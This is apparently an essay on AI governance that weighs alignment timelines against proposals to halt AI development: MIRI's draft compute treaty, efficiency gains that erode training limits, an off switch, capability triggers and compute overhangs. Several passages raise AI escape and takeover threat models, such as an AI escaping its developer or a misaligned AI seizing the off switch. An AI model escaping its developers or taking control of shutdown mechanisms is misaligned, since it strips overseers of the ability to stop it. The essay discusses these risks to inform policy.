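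Surveys and essays have mostly asked whether alignment will finish in time, which depends on both N and A. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers don't think their field is on track to solve the problem. A critic of the survey thought its respondents probably had more time to spare and were less involved in the field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reviewed the main research programmes and found very little work that addressed the core difficulties with a plan for solving them in under five years. *How hard a problem is alignment* comes closest to estimating N. It compares alignment with other large problems by how much work each took and how far people had got after a similar amount of effort. Its answer to whether alignment will be done in time is "Very likely not", but that answer assumes its author's own timelines.

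What remains is a handful of remarks and plans, most of which their authors would not call forecasts.

| Source | Time | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Four months, in place of "many years" for people alone | Mostly AI |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023) | Four years for the core technical problems | People, then AI |
| MIRI (2017) | Several years of major effort might be nearly enough | People |
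| Plan A (2026) | About ten years after a deal | Mostly AI from the fifth year |
| Soares's simplified example (2022) | At least 25 years | People |
| Yudkowsky | More than 30–50 years | People at present levels of ability |
| MIRI (2025) | Possibly several generations | People |

Some of the disagreement comes from who does the work and some from what counts as finished, but four months and fifty years still differ by a factor of 150. The model's spread of 1.2 puts the middle 80% of the probability in a range whose ends differ by a factor of about 22. Taking all these opinions seriously would require a spread closer to 2. If the median time needed is five years, 90% confidence would then take 65 years of work instead of 23.

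A defender of Plan A, arguing with supporters of a shutdown, said the important question is how much each extra year that governments or companies gain at takeoff raises the chance of success. The defender's group was trying to survey the people whose judgement it most respected on that question. The defender expected years or decades of delay to raise the chance substantially, and thought only someone extremely pessimistic about current alignment plans would reject Plan A.

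## Whether to stop now or later when the date is unknown

Nobody knows how long alignment will take or when superintelligence will arrive, so governments that wanted to stop would have to choose when without knowing either. Supporters of an immediate halt see this uncertainty as a reason to stop now, because people lose some years of better AI if governments stop too early, but may not get another chance if they stop too late. The same reasoning would have supported a halt in 1990, though, so supporters also need some evidence that waiting is dangerous now.

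### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, offer the most detailed evidence. Under their draft treaty, America and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Some near-leading models of 2025 took slightly more than that to train, such as DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep running their existing models.

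The limit is so low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it, so they leave a wide margin. People lose little from this margin if superintelligence is close, but if it is thirty years away, they could lose decades of harmless improvements.

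Their main reason for not waiting is that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Until then, governments only need to control training, which takes thousands of chips and is fairly easy to see. Afterwards, they must also control how people use the finished system, which takes much more invasive monitoring. An AI that can do much of AI research causes the same problem, because its owners could use it to find more efficient training methods and get around hardware limits.

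In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That became harder to believe in November 2026, when METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The finding supports Scher and colleagues' claim that waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce. It also means a treaty signed now would probably need the stricter monitoring they had hoped to avoid.

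They also worry about the spread of chips. They think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build some as they realise how much superintelligence matters. This problem grows every year, whenever superintelligence arrives. But it is a reason to start tracking chips now, which governments could do without stopping AI development.

### How quickly the limits would wear away

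Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold fall a year. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure to argue that a limit on the size of training runs can't last unless governments also restrict research.

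If the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²⁴/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. If it falls threefold each year, the model will take about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years and 2 × 10¹⁹ after ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a faster rate than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it, so the table also shows a sixfold fall. The times are for 16 H100s running at full speed, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring. Today that cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

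| Yearly fall | Needed after 5 years | Time on 16 H100s | Needed after 10 years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 2 × 10²² | 13 days | 3 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 18 minutes | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 second | 2.6 |

Once training the model takes fewer than 10²² operations, developers could do it without telling anyone. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor to a third each year, reaching single chips after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to eventually become dangerous, and they don't think monitoring those would be morally desirable.

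The compute needed to train a model of a given capability may fall faster or slower than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the threefold figure covers only the first stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. Models from 2023 to 2025 suggest a 16- to 60-fold fall per year, and the post forecasts about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At twentyfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in eighteen months.

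Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives its author's own views, cites published estimates that the computation needed falls by between 1.1 and 300 times a year, and offers a guess of tenfold. It also gives a reason to think that a treaty would slow the fall, which is that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. The transformer, for example, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. So part of the measured gain may have come from companies training larger models, which the treaty would stop. One study that allows for this gives a fall of 2.23 times a year, the figure in the first row of the table.

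Other gains would probably continue under a treaty. The post attributes much of the progress to better training data, including data that larger models produce. In one early example, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of its capability with about 3% of the computation. Developers could still use powerful models from before the treaty to train smaller ones, so inspectors would have to watch for this too.

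The faster rates in the table also can't continue for long. They imply that a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be trained in one second on a few chips in 2036, which is very unlikely. The arithmetic is most useful for the first five years or so, and for showing how much a halt depends on controlling research.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ operations to train with today's methods. If governments limited only the size of training runs, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would prevent one for about eight years if the operations needed fell threefold each year, and for about five if they fell sixfold. For the limit to work for fifty years, governments would have to hold the yearly fall to a factor of about 1.2. The institute thinks alignment may take generations, so its halt has to include a ban on research. If a dangerous system would instead take 10³⁵ operations,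 the limit would last 23 years at a threefold yearly fall, even without a ban. The argument is therefore weaker for people who expect superintelligence to be distant because it needs enormous computing power.

The case for stopping now is no weaker for people who think superintelligence needs a new idea. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and that a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's. Either kind of advance could make the treaty's limits useless with little warning, whereas a steady threefold fall each year would at least let governments see that the treaty was becoming unstable.

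The research ban would cover new training methods and more efficient chips but allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes enforcement more plausible, although millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could probably hide work on a different kind of AI.

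### A halt that ends on conditions

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls against misuse. After that, Scher and colleagues would also want a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments would review the treaty every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

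A halt that ends when certain conditions are met suits an uncertain N, because it can be short if alignment turns out to be easy. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but think it might not be enough. Similarly, in the probability model used earlier, five years of research has a 50% chance of being enough if the median time needed is five years, but only about a 7% chance if the median is thirty.

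A halt could instead have a fixed length, such as twenty years. Businesses could plan around it, and nobody could extend it forever by raising the standard of proof. In the same model, twenty years would be enough 88% of the time if the median time needed is five years, and 37% of the time if it is thirty. When the halt ended, governments would face the same decision again, on a date unrelated to how the research was going.

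The conditions for ending the halt might never be met. During the halt, researchers could study only models about as capable as today's, unless inspectors made exceptions. They might get excellent results on those models without showing that their methods would work on much more capable ones. Experts who thought alignment needed late experiments would then never agree that the condition had been met. Changes to the treaty would also need the consent of every country on its governing council, initially America and China, so either could keep the restrictions in place by itself.

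In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, also called for a ban until certain conditions are met. In the wording that Scher and colleagues quote, the ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The public could refuse even after researchers had solved alignment, so the length of this ban doesn't depend on N alone. The statement is also much less specific than the treaty. People who agree that nobody should build superintelligence can still disagree about whether the ban should stop today's training runs or only those that come close to superintelligence. For someone who thinks superintelligence is thirty years away, this difference accounts for most of the ban's downside.

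### Building the off switch first

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also proposes that governments that aren't ready to stop build an off switch, so that they can stop later. They would learn where the AI chips are, acquire the legal power to shut projects down, and set up institutions that could enforce a worldwide halt for decades. The switch could have several levels, so that governments could stop only one kind of activity, or stop for only a few months. Barnett and Scher think this should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that alignment is hard, because the same powers would help against terrorism and other threats.

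They still expect to use the off switch. They would prefer to build it and then move to an international halt, and they think other courses carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI escaping from its developer, then become a pause of months or years while governments work out something more permanent. America might stop first and use its lead to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between America and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years.

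People who want an immediate halt and people who want an off switch would do much the same work first. In one possible path, described in the fuller version of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, America and China first exchange information and track chips, then give each other notice of large training runs, and then test their inspections before any limits take effect. The proposals differ mainly over what to do once the inspections are ready. MIRI would impose the limits at once, while someone who expects superintelligence to be far off could choose not to impose them yet.

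Starting this work early makes sense even on fairly long timelines. America and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before they signed the START treaty in 1991. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a century. A lognormal curve fitted to his median and the lower end of that interval gives about a 10% chance that such AI arrives within three years, 21% within five and 41% within nine. So even on his dates, a negotiation that began in 2026 and took as long as START would have about a 40% chance of finishing too late.

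An off switch has drawbacks even when nobody is using it. It needs most of the chip monitoring that Ramez Naam, in his objections to Plan A, called a recipe for authoritarianism. Barnett and Scher also ask how to stop hackers, a misaligned AI or would-be dictators from taking control of it. The switch could also become useless if developers release a dangerous model for anybody to download, because governments may have no way to recall it.

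### Stopping when a test says so

With an off switch in place, governments could agree in advance to stop when AI reaches a measured level of capability. Such a trigger seems ideal for someone who doesn't know the date, because it requires no sacrifice until the danger is near. Barnett and Scher suggest thresholds for deciding which models are too dangerous to release openly, and these could also serve as triggers for a halt. One is AI that makes AI research five times faster, and another is the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

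Governments would have to decide what "five times faster" means. The twelvefold gain in productivity that Anthropic's employees reported to METR would already have met the trigger, but METR's estimate of the company's progress, less than a doubling, is well below it. A company that wanted to continue would choose METR's measure. METR also needed 11 weeks and a great deal of cooperation to produce its estimate.

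The time between the trigger and the danger might be short. In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier on algorithmic progress passes five around April 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December. If evaluators took 11 weeks to confirm that the multiplier had passed five, and governments then took the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for gathering chips into monitored sites, only about six weeks would remain for political decisions. If the takeoff were five times slower, nearly three years would remain. Governments with a working off switch would no longer need most of the 120 days, so a trigger is much more useful to governments that have prepared.

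Tests also measure a model after it has been trained. If one generation of AI is safe and the next can defeat its makers, a trigger that responds to the second comes too late. Barnett and Scher say that the tests have to be forward-looking, and that humanity loses if governments press the switch too late. A lower trigger would help, but the lower it is set, the more it resembles the fixed limit in the draft treaty and the more likely it is to stop development unnecessarily.

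The value of an off switch therefore depends on how likely governments are to finish it in time and, if they do, to press it in time. Suppose it takes three years to build. On Ord's dates, governments would have a 90% chance of finishing it in time. If they then had an 80% chance of pressing it in time, the overall chance of stopping in time would be 72%. For someone who puts the chance of finishing in time at 40%, the overall chance would be 32%. People with long timelines have good reason to prefer an off switch to an immediate halt, provided that they trust governments to press it. Improving the tests would help them more than building the switch faster, but the reverse holds for people with short timelines.

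### Stopping too early

Even people who would eventually want a halt have reasons not to start one now, including that it might end before anybody needs it. Even treaties of unlimited duration can end. Scher and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which America left in 2019. Lifland's estimate of how quickly a deal would fail implies that a halt would last about a decade on average.

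But a complete freeze on development would delay superintelligence by the length of the freeze, whenever it began. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in year 15, a 12-year freeze moves it to year 27, whether the freeze starts in year 1 or year 10. A halt that collapses early is wasted only if development continues during it, as in Plan A, or if the years gained early are worth less to researchers than later ones would be. They may well be, since later researchers would have better models to study. But a government that doesn't know the date can't reliably time a late halt. If it plans to start in year 10, superintelligence will sometimes arrive before then.

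No real halt would stop everything. Factories might keep making chips, and when the halt ended, companies could use the accumulated computing power to make up lost progress quickly. People usually call this a compute overhang. The draft treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring, so it could lead to an overhang.

How much an overhang matters depends on what else continues during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year in 2024. If we combine a fourfold rise with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, normal progress is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computing power each year. Suppose that during a five-year halt the stock of chips doubles every year, and the largest possible training run grows with it. At the end there would be 32 times as many chips, worth about 1.4 years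 of normal progress, so the halt would have gained about 3.6 years. If the research ban also failed, and efficiency continued to improve threefold a year, the halt would have gained only 1.4 years.

On these assumptions, an overhang would reduce the value of a halt without cancelling it. The more serious problem is that when the halt ends, companies could skip a generation or more of AI and lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of the models in between. This risk is much greater if the treaty collapses than if governments lift it on purpose, because they could then release the computing power gradually.

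Governments could also stop chip production. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on new production or the destruction of existing chips, and estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided that keeping the benefits of existing AI was worth the extra risk, because they think inspectors could track the chips. Ord suggests restricting the few companies that make the most important chipmaking equipment. If governments wait ten years to stop, the overhang will probably be larger, because the world will have far more chips than it does today, and a country that broke the treaty could race ahead faster.

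A false alarm might do more lasting damage. People who had given up better medicine and cheaper goods for a halt that seemed pointless might refuse a second one, as Bostrom fears. This risk is greater for an immediate halt if superintelligence is far off, because the public would wait for years without seeing the danger. Triggers carry the risk too. If each year's tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 14% over three years and 54% over fifteen. Repeated testing is therefore less reliable on long timelines than it first appears.

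Advocates can reply that a mild response does less harm when it is wrong. An off switch with several levels would let governments respond to a doubtful test result with a pause of a few weeks. Ord adds that a halt might become easier to maintain with time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end. It might also become easier to start, because he expects AI to become visibly dangerous as it approaches the ability to take over. Leaders who now have to follow an abstract argument would then only need to look at what existing systems can do. This depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to see the danger before it is too late. Yudkowsky thinks a halt will become politically harder, because businesses will depend on the newest models. Both effects seem likely, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

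### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's position shows that someone can expect a fairly long wait and still want a ban. He thinks self-improving AI will more likely than not fail to cause an intelligence explosion, but he can't rule out that dangerous AI will arrive within nine months. He considers "we don't know" the best short summary of the evidence, and objects to officials who treat it as permission to assume whichever date they like. He compares the situation to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks that would take years to finish.

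The example supports preparing for several dates at once, but it doesn't show that the town should evacuate today. Ord argues for a ban on other grounds, which apply equally whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2060. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks nobody has the right to impose such a risk before most of the world has seriously considered it. He would also find it very hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it.

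He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes by default after a pause, while a moratorium continues until society decides there is a strong case for ending it. He doesn't know whether to limit capability itself, its yearly increase, or the computing power that companies may use for automated AI research, or where to set the limit. A ceiling close to superintelligence would sacrifice little if the danger is decades away, but many companies might gather just below it, ready to race if it were lifted. A limit on yearly increases would avoid some of this crowding and would constrain development only if progress accelerated, so it seems to suit someone with Ord's timelines better than MIRI's fixed limit would.

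Ord thinks people give up too easily on verifying a treaty. During the Cold War, America and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they were scrapping bombers, and somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in much the same way. He says people find ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, which is another reason to begin before anybody knows the date.

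Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar case to people who already want a halt. Some of them tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously, because her strategy takes three to six years, though she expects it to bring benefits along the way. They grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need many people to cooperate, and hope instead that a video will go viral. She suspects that some repeat a three-year deadline to themselves because it means the effort will soon be over, one way or the other. She thinks panic makes them jump between short projects that achieve little. She wants campaigners to prepare for a long effort and live good lives during it.

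A reader asked Elmore whether this meant abandoning the cases in which superintelligence arrives soonest. She replied that people who say they are working on those cases may only be panicking, and that if they can do nothing useful in three years, they should choose something that takes longer. This is sensible, but how much value a slow campaign loses depends on the forecast. On Ord's dates, a campaign that produces results only after five years loses about a fifth of its value to the chance that AI arrives first, so it needs to be only about 1.3 times as effective as a quick one to be better. With a median three years away and the same spread, it would lose about 70% and need to be more than three times as effective. It might still be, if quick campaigns achieve as little as Elmore thinks.
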